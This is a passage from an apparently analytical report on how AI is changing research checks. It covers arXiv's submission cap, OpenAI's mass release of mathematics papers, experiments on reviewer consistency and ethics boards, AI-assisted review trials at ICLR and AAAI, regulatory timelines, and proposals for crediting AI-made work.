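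Each ban takes work because, according to The Next Web, a section chair has to confirm it and the author can appeal. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson, a research-integrity specialist at Northwestern University, points out that Zhao and colleagues' estimates imply thousands of offending manuscripts a year on arXiv alone. Pursuing them all would take a great deal of staff time, but authors would have little reason to change if arXiv pursued only a few. Sigurðsson adds that arXiv's detection tools go out of date quickly as AI improves and authors learn to get around them.

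Monthly submissions to arXiv kept rising. They first exceeded 30,000 in March 2026, two months before the ban, and were about a third higher in September. On 1 October, arXiv announced the cap, which applies one limit to everyone. Moderators could already limit individual authors at their discretion. In a statement that Gault quotes, Dietterich says that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, which can delay other people's papers by days or weeks.

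The cap takes up no moderator time because it requires only counting papers, not deciding whether an author checked her work. Author sign-off was a weak check on quality, and this led to a limit on the number of papers. If authors' signatures had reliably meant that someone had read the paper, arXiv could have accepted 40,000 submissions a month with much less screening.

The cap works out at 24 papers a year for one person. A careful scientist who could vouch for 30 would lose six, and someone willing to sign 18,000 would lose nearly all of them. In that sense the rule is reasonably well targeted, even though it treats both people the same way. Apart from the NIH's limit of six grant applications a year, it is the first limit on authors discussed here that better AI can't loosen.

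arXiv's cap applies to each person who submits, so a laboratory of ten could presumably get around it by taking turns, posting 240 papers a year. The cap should still shorten the queue if most of the surge comes from a few prolific individuals, as Dietterich believes, but it will do very little if the surge comes from many more people each writing one or two papers. arXiv introduced the cap too recently for anyone to know its effect.

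The wider harm to research is probably small for now. Few people write more than two good papers a month, and those who do can post the rest elsewhere. But preprints are the main reason slow peer review doesn't delay the next piece of research. If most preprint servers began to ration papers, a laboratory with strong AI and careful staff would lose some of its advantage because of what other people had posted.

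### OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers

He and Bu mention a Stanford conference, the Open Conference of AI Agents for Science, which required authors to list an AI system first, and they welcome it as an experiment. The requirement reverses the usual authorship rule but doesn't settle who checks the work.

A much larger test of that question came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced largely by an unreleased AI model. Under arXiv's new cap, one person would need 30 years to post them all. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes the release in an article published by ACS (2026), Australia's professional society for computing. The papers concern 372 open problems, and some claim significant advances on famous ones such as the Riemann hypothesis.

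Within days OpenAI had retracted three papers because of an elementary error and amended several others after finding mistakes that invalidated their results. Three retractions in 722 papers is a low rate, but hardly anyone can have read most of the papers by then. Lee concludes that OpenAI did not vet them sufficiently before release. When she asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results, the reply described it as a serious hallucination, though a model's output is poor evidence of whether a proof is right or wrong.

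OpenAI did some of what journals expect of an accountable author. It took advice on the release from an independent group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and it withdrew papers when they failed. Readers therefore had an organisation to complain to, but they could not assume that some person had understood each argument and was prepared to explain it.

Much of the checking therefore fell to readers. A mathematician normally checks her own proof before submitting it, because her reputation suffers if it is wrong, and a referee then checks it again. At 50 hours per paper, one careful reading of all 722 would take 24 mathematicians a year. It could take longer, since Lee says some long, technical papers take years to review.

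Readers also have less reason than usual to do this work. One of Lee's senior colleagues tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Somebody could presumably turn such a paper into a clear argument, but they might get little credit because OpenAI would already have claimed the result. Lee asks who should have to do this. She also worries that students and early-career researchers may find their problems already solved by someone with a powerful model. Mathematicians' reactions ranged from calling the release the most significant moment in the history of their subject to comparing it to dung.

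The lost recognition matters less if others can still use the results. A mathematician who needs a theorem as one step in her own proof can use it once she knows it is true, whoever or whatever proved it. But if she wants to apply the proof's method to another problem, an unreadable proof is of little help even when it is correct.

### Where Lean replaces a human check

Software such as Lean can do part of this checking. OpenAI says it has formalised 300 of the main results, meaning it has translated them into a form such software can check. Until recently, formalising a proof took so much expert labour that people mostly did it for problems that were already solved. AI systems can now do much of the translation.

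If the software accepts a proof, a referee no longer needs to search it for a faulty step, but she still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the paper. Suppose a paper claims that every network of a certain kind has some useful property, but because of a slip in the formal definition, no network can satisfy it. The formal statement is then trivially true because it applies to no networks, and the software will correctly accept it. Lee warns that people and AI systems do not always formalise results correctly, and says that AI-generated formalisations, including the one for OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes claim, have had problems.

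Checking a statement and its definitions usually takes far less time than checking a long proof. If it took two hours a paper instead of 50, the 24 years of reading would fall to about one. That estimate covers only checking whether the results are true. People would still need as long as they do now to decide which results matter and to explain the ideas behind them, unless AI learns to write clearer papers.

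Most sciences can't use this shortcut, because Lean can verify that a conclusion follows from its assumptions but not that a laboratory ran the experiment it describes or that a patient recovered. The nearest equivalent in use for biomedical papers is software that checks only whether the cited papers exist.

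## Experiments on what human reviewers add and how AI changes their work

Software can check a formal proof, but people still need to examine most research. Requiring human review is worth the time only if reviewers catch problems that would otherwise get through. Researchers have tested whether they do by giving two groups of reviewers the same papers, and American investigators tested it by sending ethics boards a study that no board should have approved. Those tests predate today's AI systems, but two large conferences have since tried adding AI to their reviews.

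### Two committees for the same papers

The best-known tests took place at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In computer science, conferences review and publish papers much as journals do in other fields. In 2014 the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that, of the 166 papers that completed both reviews, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about 43. Each committee therefore rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

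The organisers repeated the test in 2021, when the conference was receiving more than five times as many papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23 percent. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed about 35 percent. As in the first test, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

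Human review at NeurIPS was thus better than chance, but not by much, and it had not become noticeably less reliable as the conference grew. By 2021 the conference had more than 8,000 reviewers. A field can apparently expand human review several times over without making its decisions more arbitrary, at least when many authors can also serve as reviewers.

Most of the disagreements were not about errors. In 2021 the organisers accepted any paper that either committee wanted unless it had a fatal flaw, and they turned down only four papers for that reason. Many of the other disputed papers were borderline. If near misses count as agreement, such as a borderline acceptance by one committee and a rejection by the other, the rate of disagreement falls to 16 percent. The committees agreed least about which papers were outstanding. One chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose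 25, but only three were on both lists.

Reviewers seem better at spotting weak papers than at choosing among good ones. In 2021, a paper rejected by one committee had only a 15 percent chance of being accepted by the other. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence found no relationship between accepted papers' scores and their citations. But among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but this suggests that required review is more useful for keeping out bad work than for selecting the best.

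The experiments also give a rough idea of what a conference would lose by using fewer reviewers. Nearly every paper in 2021 had at least three, and the correlation between the two committees' average initial scores was 0.575, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Using one reviewer instead of three would save two-thirds of the reviewing hours but, by the standard formula for averaging independent ratings, would cut the correlation to about 0.3.

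Cortes and Lawrence warn against treating consistency as the goal. Two committees that chose papers by counting their references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Similarly, an AI reviewer that gave a paper the same score every time it reviewed it would do very well in a NeurIPS-style test, but it might make the same mistake about every paper of a certain kind. When human reviewers disagree, an unusual paper that one committee dislikes has some chance with another.

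The 2021 reviewers could also flag papers that raised ethical concerns. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Most of these reviewers were not ethics specialists, and they were unsure what to flag, so the result is weak evidence about trained ethics boards.

### A fictitious study for three ethics boards

In 2008 and 2009, investigators from GAO, the congressional audit office, tested ethics boards more directly by inventing a medical device company with a mailbox for an address. They sent three independent boards a vague plan for testing a device that was supposed to help women heal after surgery, along with a forged CV and medical licence for the researcher. The device resembled several of the FDA's published examples of significant-risk devices.

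Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress that one of the three boards approved the study unanimously after asking for a more readable consent form. According to the minutes, its members thought the device was "probably very safe". They had accepted a false statement that the FDA had already cleared it for sale, though a quick search of the agency's public database would have cast doubt on this. The other two boards asked so many questions that the investigators gave up. One wanted the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan, and the other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would mark his incisions. But none of the three questioned the forged CV or licence.

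The board that approved the study was Coast IRB in Colorado, which announced within weeks that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. In a statement quoted by ProPublica, Coast said it had thought its members' professional credentials protected the system.

Three boards are too few to estimate how often this happens, especially since GAO chose boards with relatively light paperwork. But the test shows that a unanimous vote at a full meeting can be close to nominal sign-off. Kutz also cites an earlier GAO report, from 1996, which found that some boards spent only one or two minutes on each review. In that report, GAO said pressures on time and resources were among the factors weakening oversight.

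GAO also invented an ethics board and registered it with the Department of Health and Human Services. The fake company then named this board as its reviewer in a formal promise to follow the federal rules, and the department approved the promise. Three employees handled about 600 such forms a month, so they had less than an hour for each. The department did not check whether the information on the forms was true.

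AI would probably have helped the boards avoid some of these failures. Software can search the FDA's database in seconds, and it could check a licence number against a state's register if the register is online. But AI would also have helped the investigators, who gave up on two boards because they lacked the time and expertise to invent what the boards asked for. An AI system could now write plausible animal results in minutes, so a board that relies on good questions to expose fraud may need to check more of the answers at their source.

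### AI feedback at ICLR

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine-learning conference, ran a randomised trial of an AI system that commented on reviewers' drafts rather than reviewing papers itself. The system read each draft alongside the paper, suggested how to make vague criticisms more specific, pointed to passages that might answer the reviewer's questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore its suggestions.

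*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) covers 44,831 reviews, about half of which were randomly selected for AI feedback. Reviewers substantially revised 26.6 percent of the 18,946 reviews that received comments. In the control group, they revised 9.4 percent. The comparison slightly favours the AI system because the 26.6 percent figure excludes reviews that were already good enough to need no feedback.

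Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 percent of the time. All 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the comparison tests the advice when reviewers follow it. Overall, reviewers adopted 17.7 percent of the suggestions.

The feedback made reviews clearer but didn't noticeably change which papers the conference accepted. It accepted 32.3 percent of the papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8 percent of those with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The feedback may still have been useful, since authors also use reviews to improve their papers.

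Reviewers also showed no sign of saving time. Each run of the system took about a minute and cost 50 cents, but the reviewers who revised their reviews added an average of 80 words. Authors then wrote slightly longer replies, and reviewers' answers to those were slightly longer too. This kind of help probably adds a little to the human hours spent on each paper and makes the reviews better.

### An AI review for every paper at AAAI

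AAAI, another major AI conference, went further for its 2026 meeting by giving every paper that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human ones. It had received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and had nearly tripled its committee to more than 28,000 people. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI system produced all 22,977 reviews in less than a day, at under a dollar each. OpenAI donated the computing credits.

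The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and the conference did not use them to replace anyone. The pilot shows that AI reviews are cheap at this scale, but it did not test what happens when a conference uses fewer people.

Authors and committee members filled in 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews. On average, they rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was 0.67 points on a five-point scale, for identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. Answering was voluntary, so people with strong opinions about AI may be overrepresented. Authors were more favourable than committee members, who had to decide what to do with the criticisms.

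Of the committee members who responded, 46.6 percent said the AI review raised concerns that a human would have had trouble finding, and 49.4 percent said it missed points that a human would probably have caught. These answers suggest that AI and human reviewers make somewhat different mistakes, and a second reviewer is most useful when that is the case.

Biswas and colleagues tested the review system on published papers into which a language model had inserted 783 errors. The system found 63.9 percent of them, while the same kind of model given a single instruction to review the paper found 42.9 percent. The system found 76 percent of the errors of technical correctness but only 45 percent of those concerning a paper's significance. An intermediate stage had found 53 percent of the significance errors, so a person who read only the final review would not see some of the errors the system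 had detected.

These rates are hard to compare with human performance because Biswas and colleagues didn't give people the same altered papers. Errors that a language model inserts may also be easier for another model to find than errors that scientists make. Still, a check that finds more than half of the inserted errors for less than a dollar is probably worth having. Its main drawback is the time people spend reading the output, and some respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long and made extra work.

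### AI and ethics applications

There is less evidence of this kind about ethics boards. Much of the research concerns the clerical work that supports their decisions, and the rules already let software do that work. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* describes a British test in which three AI systems checked the information sheets from six clinical trial applications against national standards. Two reviewers scored the answers without knowing which system had produced them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate and found more departures from the standards than the other two. Six applications are too few to show how often the systems would miss a rare but serious problem.

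*Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o could extract a study's purpose, design, risks and benefits from Japanese protocols and consent forms. A board member with an accurate summary could find the important passages faster, but would still have to decide whether the benefits justified the risks.

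AI may save boards more time by improving applications before researchers submit them. *EthicAlly* (2025) presents a prototype that shows researchers in the social sciences and humanities which problems a committee is likely to raise. Its creator expects such tools to reduce committees' workload but does not claim that they automate committees' decisions. Better applications should also need fewer rounds of questions, which caused much of the delay in New South Wales.

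Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026) go further in *Mirror*, proposing a group of AI agents to assist with the ethics review itself. If such a system and a board reviewed the same protocols, their rate of agreement would be hard to interpret because boards don't agree with each other. In the study that Patel and colleagues followed, an AI system would have agreed with 79 percent of the boards if it required documented consent and 21 percent if it didn't, but neither figure shows which answer was better. A fair test would need at least two boards per protocol, so that the AI system's disagreement with a board could be compared with the boards' disagreement with each other. It would also need some protocols with known faults, like the one GAO sent.

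*Chat-IRB?*, an interview about a proposed system for ethics boards, discusses training AI on boards' past decisions. This approach has a similar problem, because the AI would learn the boards' habits, including the unnecessary ones, and might apply them more consistently than people do.

### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

Rules that require human sign-off rely on the reviewer to notice when an AI system's output is wrong. The main reason to doubt that reviewers will do so is automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much. *Chat-IRB?* raises the possibility that review board members would start to see the system as an expert and accept its suggestions at face value.

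Neither AAAI's committee members nor ICLR's reviewers simply accepted the AI feedback. If people at AAAI erred at all, they seem to have given the AI review too little weight. Only 13.8 percent of the responding committee members said it changed their evaluation of the paper, although far more said it had found something a person would struggle to find. ICLR's reviewers ignored most of the suggestions they received.

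This is only weak evidence that signers would be equally independent elsewhere. Reviewers at both conferences still had to write their own reviews, and those at ICLR had finished a draft before the AI system commented on it. The AI reviews at AAAI also made no recommendation that anyone could adopt. By contrast, an ethics board member who receives a summary and a recommendation to approve has less work to do to agree than to disagree.

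Neither trial measured how well people catch an AI system's errors. That would require planting mistakes in the AI's output, giving professionals different amounts of time to review it, and comparing their results with those of professionals working alone. Without such a comparison, it isn't possible to say how long a reviewer must spend reading for an approval to be a real check rather than a formality.

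The GAO test comes closest, although it involved no AI. Investigators planted a false statement about FDA clearance in an otherwise plausible file, and a full board accepted it even though checking would have taken minutes. The members presumably trusted it because such statements are usually true. An AI system that is usually right would encourage the same habit. If one file in a hundred contains a serious mistake, a signer who approves everything will be right 99 times out of 100 and may not learn about the mistake until a participant is hurt. An institution could guard against this by regularly adding files with known errors and telling signers afterwards which ones they missed.

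Some deference to AI may also be reasonable. *Chat-IRB?* points out that a board may have little expertise in ethics, since a short training course doesn't provide much. If an AI system judges some questions better than the members do, overruling it more often on those questions will make their decisions worse. Members would need to know which questions those are, and the AAAI results suggest that AI's relative performance will differ between finding technical errors and judging importance.

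### An AI monitor for cancer trials

People also check how a trial is run once it is under way, and much of a trial monitor's work is visiting hospitals and comparing records. The 2026 Tufts analysis of cancer trials, reported by Axios, estimated that an AI agent for this work could shorten the development of a cancer drug by about 10 weeks and reduce operating costs by up to $5.6 million in late-stage trials. The savings would come from fewer site visits, faster enrolment and getting the data ready for analysis sooner.

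These figures come from modelling by Tufts, not from a randomised trial. Tufts used industry benchmarks and data on the actual use of Medable's monitoring agent to estimate the agent's effect on a single cancer drug programme. Other trials may have fewer unnecessary visits to remove. Axios notes that people would presumably have to verify the agent's work, which could use up some of the time saved.

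Even if the estimate is right, 10 weeks is only about 2 percent of a ten-year development programme. But a typical full-board ethics review takes six weeks, so automating the work around a human check may sometimes save more time than abolishing a separate approval.

### How far the hours could fall

Halving the hours each approval takes would double the number of studies that people can approve. None of these trials measured a fall in those hours. At the JAMA Network's journals, the few reviewers who declared AI use took slightly longer than the others. Any estimate of how much time AI could save is therefore partly a guess, and it depends on what signers stop doing once they have AI help.

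The table uses the earlier example of 20 signers who have 3,000 hours a year between them and spend six hours on each study. It assumes that one study in ten has a serious flaw, that a signer who reads everything finds 60 percent of the flaws, and that an AI check finds 64 percent, as the AAAI system did with planted errors. Of the flaws the AI check misses, a signer who reads everything is assumed to still find 60 percent, and one who reads selectively 30 percent. All these numbers are invented except the AI system's rate.

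| How the signer works | Hours per study | Studies a year | Flaws caught | Flawed studies approved a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, without AI | 6 | 500 | 60% | 20 |
| Reads everything, then the AI report | 6.5 | 462 | 86% | 7 |
| Reads the AI report and selected parts of the study | 3 | 1,000 | 75% | 25 |
| Approves on the AI report alone | 0.5 | 6,000 | 64% | 216 |

Under these assumptions, AI could halve the hours per approval and still improve the checking of each study. The signer would leave completeness checks, database searches and much of the arithmetic to software, and spend her three hours on what AI does badly, such as judging whether the research matters enough to justify its risks. If she stopped finding flaws herself, the share caught would fall from 75 to 64 percent, and 36 flawed studies a year would get through instead of 25.

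The last row shows why a low error rate per study can be misleading. Signers who rely entirely on the AI report catch slightly more flaws per study than signers without AI, but they approve twelve times as many studies, so almost eleven times as many flawed ones get through. That might be acceptable for surveys where a mistake would do little harm. It probably wouldn't be for trials of new drugs, even though every approval would have a valid signature.

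The saving could be less than half if AI reports contain many false alarms, since a person has to read and dismiss each one. Full ethics-board meetings would still take up members' time. Where a journal bans reviewers from using AI, their hours won't fall unless they ignore the ban.

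## The record of how fast the rules change

A journal's editors can lift a ban on reviewers using AI whenever they choose, but changing who must approve a drug trial can require legislation or joint action by sixteen federal agencies. The table tracks each major change since 2011, starting from its first formal proposal.

| Change | Proposed | In force | What set it off | Effect on the human requirement |
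|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Rule revision (US) | July 2011 | January 2019, single boards from January 2020 | Complaints that rules from 1991 overburdened low-risk research | Loosened |
| EU Clinical Trials Regulation | July 2012 | January 2022 | A 25 percent fall in trial applications from 2007 to 2011 | Loosened: one application and firm deadlines, with human assessors |
| FDA waiver of consent in minimal-risk trials | December 2016 | July 2017 as guidance, January 2024 as regulation | An act of Congress | Loosened for consent, though boards still decide |
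| ICH E6(R3) | November 2019 | Adopted January 2025 | New trial designs that the old text fitted badly | Slightly loosened |
| UK trial regulations | January 2022 | April 2026 | Departure from the EU and slow trials | Slightly loosened |
| Journal bans on AI authors | January 2023 | January 2023 | ChatGPT's name on papers | Tightened |
| NIH ban on AI in peer review | June 2023 | June 2023 | Fear of leaked applications | Tightened |
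| ICMJE's rules on AI | No public draft | May 2023, expanded January 2026 | Chatbots | Tightened |
| US patent guidance | October 2023 | February 2024 | A presidential order on AI | Tightened, or at least spelled out |
| Replacement patent guidance | No public draft | November 2025 | A new administration | Partly loosened |
| EU Biotech Act | December 2025 | Not yet | Competition for trials and investment | Would shorten deadlines |
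| FDA expedited IND pilot | 2026 | First applications expected in 2027 | Competition from Australia and China | None, since the FDA still decides |

Most of the changes prompted by AI took months, and nearly all of them tightened the requirement for human sign-off. Most of the changes that loosened it took four years or more and had little to do with AI. This doesn't prove that tightening is easier, because journals did much of the tightening and governments did most of the loosening. Journals can also loosen rules quickly. *Science* announced a ban on AI-written text in January 2023 and had dropped it by November.

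### Journals and the patent office

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within about two months it had at least four authorship credits on papers and preprints, according to Stokel-Walker's *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers*. *Nature* responded by banning AI authors in January 2023. On 30 January, Cal Poly's *AI-Assisted Authorship* (2023) criticized the ban and proposed asking how much of the AI's contribution survives in the final product, and whether a human would earn credit for the same kind of work. Editors were more concerned about who could be held responsible, and their view prevailed. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* describes the emerging consensus as a compromise in which authors may use AI if they disclose it.

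The later revisions mostly added detail. ICMJE added its section on AI alongside changes on misconduct, trial registration and authors' access to data, so it didn't need a separate reform to change its rules on AI. *AI and authorship*, a set of journal norms from September 2026, goes further on disclosure. Authors must give the tool's name, version and provider, and say when they used it and for which tasks. They must also verify every citation, statistical claim and conclusion.

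Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, goes further and calls on mathematics journals and conferences to make detailed disclosure mandatory. He opens the essay with a disclosure of his own, stating that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for historical cases and legal precedents and to help with the bibliography, but wrote all the text himself. But Véronique Kiermer of PLOS warns that a disclosure rule becomes a meaningless exercise if it covers spelling and grammar, according to Prothom Alo, a Bangladeshi newspaper relaying an article in *Science*.

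None of these changes let an AI system be an author, but people found ways to credit one. Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett report in *What does generative AI mean for science* that four theoretical physicists posted a paper on arXiv in February 2026 with a fifth author, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, listed "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2. The paper formally complied with the rule because every listed author was human.

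The US patent office moved nearly as fast as the journals. A presidential order in October 2023 required it to explain how the law on inventors applies to AI, and it did so within four months. It withdrew that explanation 21 months later, under a new president. The office was interpreting a statute it could not change, so the requirement for a human inventor survived the reversal. Companies now have a simpler test, but it might not last. A patent runs for 20 years from filing, so a court may judge today's AI-assisted inventions long after the office has changed its guidance again.

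### Why trial rules take years

The US health department published its first questions about revising the Common Rule in July 2011. A proposed rule followed in September 2015 and a final one in January 2017. After two postponements, institutions had to comply from January 2019, seven and a half years after the process began. Sixteen departments and agencies had to issue the same text. If a revision begun in October 2026 took as long, institutions would have to comply from the spring of 2034, so the people drafting it would have to guess what AI will be able to do by then.

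The European Commission proposed the Clinical Trials Regulation in July 2012, and the Parliament and member states adopted it in April 2014. But the law couldn't apply until the EU had a working online portal for applications, which took until January 2022. The whole process took nine and a half years, and nearly eight of those were spent waiting for the portal.

The British regulations took a little over four years from consultation to coming into force, but much of the practice was already in place. Regulators and ethics committees were already reviewing applications together, and the new law made that arrangement permanent. An authority doesn't have to wait for a new law to try a procedure that its existing powers allow.

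ICH E6(R3), the guideline on good clinical practice, took just over five years to develop even though it has no legal force of its own. Regulators from several regions and the industry's trade bodies had to agree on it, and national authorities then adopted it on their own schedules.

The proposed EU Biotech Act would cut the longest ordinary timetable for authorising a multinational trial from 106 days to 75, but people would still assess each trial. If the Parliament and member states took as long to pass the Act as they took to pass the 2014 regulation, it would become law in about September 2027.

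### Early-phase trials in the United States

The FDA's expedited IND pilot is the most concrete American proposal for starting early trials sooner. The agency could set up the pilot quickly because it keeps all its decisions.

Copying Australia would be harder. The 30-day wait is in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, so Congress would probably have to change the law to replace review with notification. The next regular opportunity is the renewal of the programme of fees that drug companies pay the FDA, which expires at the end of September 2027. Congress renews the programme every five years and has often attached other reforms.

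The FDA has more freedom over the evidence it requires, and differences in those requirements accounted for the largest part of Australia's advantage. The Petrie-Flom Center essay argues that the FDA should identify the uncertainty each major evidence requirement is meant to resolve, and accept laboratory data or a smaller study if either could resolve it. To require full validation of every potency test before the first dose, for example, the agency would have to name a danger to the first few volunteers that a simpler test would miss. It could make much of this change through guidance.

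### Prescriptions in Utah and therapy in Illinois

States have begun to change which medical tasks require a licensed person. These changes cover patient care and apply to research only by analogy, but they show how legislators react when software can do a task reserved for licensed people.

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the system can renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot excludes drugs with a high risk of abuse. Utah could move quickly because a 2024 law lets its AI office relax state rules for individual companies by agreement.

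In August 2025, by contrast, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work. The ban took effect as soon as the governor signed it.

A federal bill, the Healthy Technology Act, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA approved it. David Schweikert, a Republican congressman, introduced it in January 2025 after an earlier attempt in 2023. It went to committee and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

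Utah's method would suit some research approvals better than a general change in the law. An agency could use its existing waiver powers to let software approve minor changes to low-risk studies, with board members checking the first few hundred decisions. The agency would then know the error rate before anyone stopped checking. A board that handles 120 such changes a year would need about two years to reach 250 decisions, so several institutions would have to pool their cases.

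### A certifying author or a guarantor

In the earlier example, the professor who approved a fully automated paper had done too little of the research to be its author. Brian Earp, a bioethicist at the National University of Singapore, suggests that at least one person could serve as a "certifying author" who verifies the final results, according to Prothom Alo. Schuklenk makes a similar proposal, but he would have journals stop asking who the author is and instead require a guarantor, an identifiable person who warrants that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who accepts professional consequences if they aren't. He notes that Drummond Rennie of *JAMA* and his colleagues argued for guarantors well before AI could write papers.

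The professor could serve in either role if she checked the paper properly. In *Authorship Without Writing*, Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest that she might not need a new role. They liken a person who uses a language model to a senior author, who may direct a project while junior colleagues write it up. The comparison is weaker if the professor gave little direction, because a senior author usually shapes the work and can question the people who did it.

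David Resnik of the NIH objects that people cannot morally take responsibility for something they don't understand. If nobody understands what the AI did, he says, nobody should publish the paper. He wants scientists to supervise each stage instead of certifying the result.

Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, address the case of a paper with no eligible author. They would require people to contribute more from the start. If a project has already run without that contribution, they suggest, as a second-best option, that someone audit the data, propose another interpretation or repeat an experiment. They acknowledge the objection that so much supervision defeats the purpose of an autonomous system, but reply that efficiency shouldn't come at the expense of rigour and accountability. However, they limit their demand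 for close oversight to "this very early stage", and can imagine high levels of automation in routine work such as molecular screening and carbon dating.

Earp and Resnik disagree most clearly about results that a person can check but not understand. Suppose Lean accepts a long AI-written proof, and a mathematician confirms that the formal statement matches the theorem. She can vouch that the theorem is true without being able to explain why. She could presumably sign as Earp's certifying author, but Resnik's principle seems to rule that out.

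Resnik's principle looks too strict for this case. Scientists already answer for results from instruments and statistical software whose inner workings they don't fully understand, and Resnik and colleagues themselves classify AI systems as tools of this kind. The scientist needs to understand how reliable the tool is for the job. His objection is much stronger when that reliability can't be checked. For example, a doctor who certifies an AI system's analysis of a drug trial can't know that it handled the missing patients sensibly unless she understands what it did with them.

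The choice greatly affects output. If certifying a formally verified result, as Earp's rule requires, takes two hours and understanding the proof, as Resnik's requires, takes 50, a scientist with 1,500 hours a year could sign 750 papers under Earp's rule and 30 under Resnik's. The two rules would require much more similar amounts of work for research that software can't verify.

### Changing who gets the credit

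Some proposals would change authorship rules more broadly. *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* recommends that all authors answer for their own contributions and that at least some ensure that questions about any part of the work are investigated. It was written for large collaborations and keeps the requirement that authors be human. Teixeira da Silva (2024) imagines a form of publishing in which AI systems have a fair chance of authorship, and suggests that the present restrictions may come partly from fear of being outperformed by AI.

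Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, proposes listing the people who built the model. Its precedent is the paper confirming the Higgs boson, which names the "ATLAS Collaboration" on its author line and almost three thousand people at the end. A corresponding author would handle the legal duties. This would credit people and give readers a contact, but an engineer who worked on the model's training data would know no more about a particular proof than any other reader.

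### Identifiers, grades and separate venues

Under the *AICID* proposal, each AI system that writes papers would have a permanent number linked to its operator's ORCID, the standard identifier for human researchers. The record would show the model and version, and a journal's submission system could read it and reject the paper or send it to a suitable editor. If the data turned out to be invented, investigators would know whom to contact.

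According to the proposal, this would make disclosure enforceable without relying on authors' good will. That seems too optimistic, because an author who conceals AI use can leave the number out. The number would work better for tracing errors among people who disclose their AI use. Resnik and colleagues favour tracking numbers for that purpose, like the serial numbers on laboratory equipment, without treating the system as an author. They point out that it is hard to say when an updated system has become a different one. *AICID* leaves that decision to the operator, so two laboratories using the same models might number them differently, which would make error rates harder to compare.

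Computer scientists at the University of Houston have proposed that reviewers first decide whether a paper is valid and new, then separately grade the human contribution, as summarised in Yanjiang's *When Machines Write Science*. Category A covers work that existing AI systems could have done alone, Category B work that needed human direction at identifiable stages, and Category C work that was beyond what AI could do. Journals would also reserve some slots for openly automated research, which would help reviewers learn what such work looks like.

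This would let valid automated papers into journals without pretending a person did the research. But the grade depends on what AI could do on the day of submission, so reviewers would need to keep up with AI as well as their own field. The same paper might be Category C in January and Category A in December. Grading would also take up reviewers' scarce time, and it would affect only credit.

Separate venues can publish AI-generated research without existing journals having to be persuaded to accept it. *AICID* mentions two: aiXiv, a preprint server designed for such research, and AgentRxiv, where AI agents can post papers and build on one another's work. Even these aren't strictly necessary. In *Project Rachel*, Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2026) created an AI academic called Rachel So and put more than ten of her papers on an ordinary web server, because journals and preprint servers would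 not take them. Google Scholar indexed the papers, a bachelor's thesis cited one, and a computer science journal invited her to review a manuscript, apparently without realising that she was software. The team declined the invitation.

Two of the three people behind Project Rachel also wrote the AICID proposal, and they want publishers to accept AI authors. Project Rachel shows that the rules do little to stop AI-made papers from circulating, but one citation in a thesis is poor evidence that many scientists would trust such work.

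### The Leiden Declaration and its critics

The fullest defence of human authorship comes from mathematicians. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), published on 2 June with the International Mathematical Union's endorsement, calls for action on AI's effects on mathematical research. According to IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, it urges mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and to affirm "the humanity of authorship" by taking responsibility for their work. The declaration's *Signatories* page has listed 4,443 names.

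Some mathematicians refused to sign the declaration because they think an AI system that finds a valid proof should get the credit. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, a blog post defending the declaration, replies that human authorship is a political position, a choice about how mathematicians want to organise their profession. On this view, an example of an AI-made proof can't refute the position, because nobody claimed to have derived it from the concept of an author.

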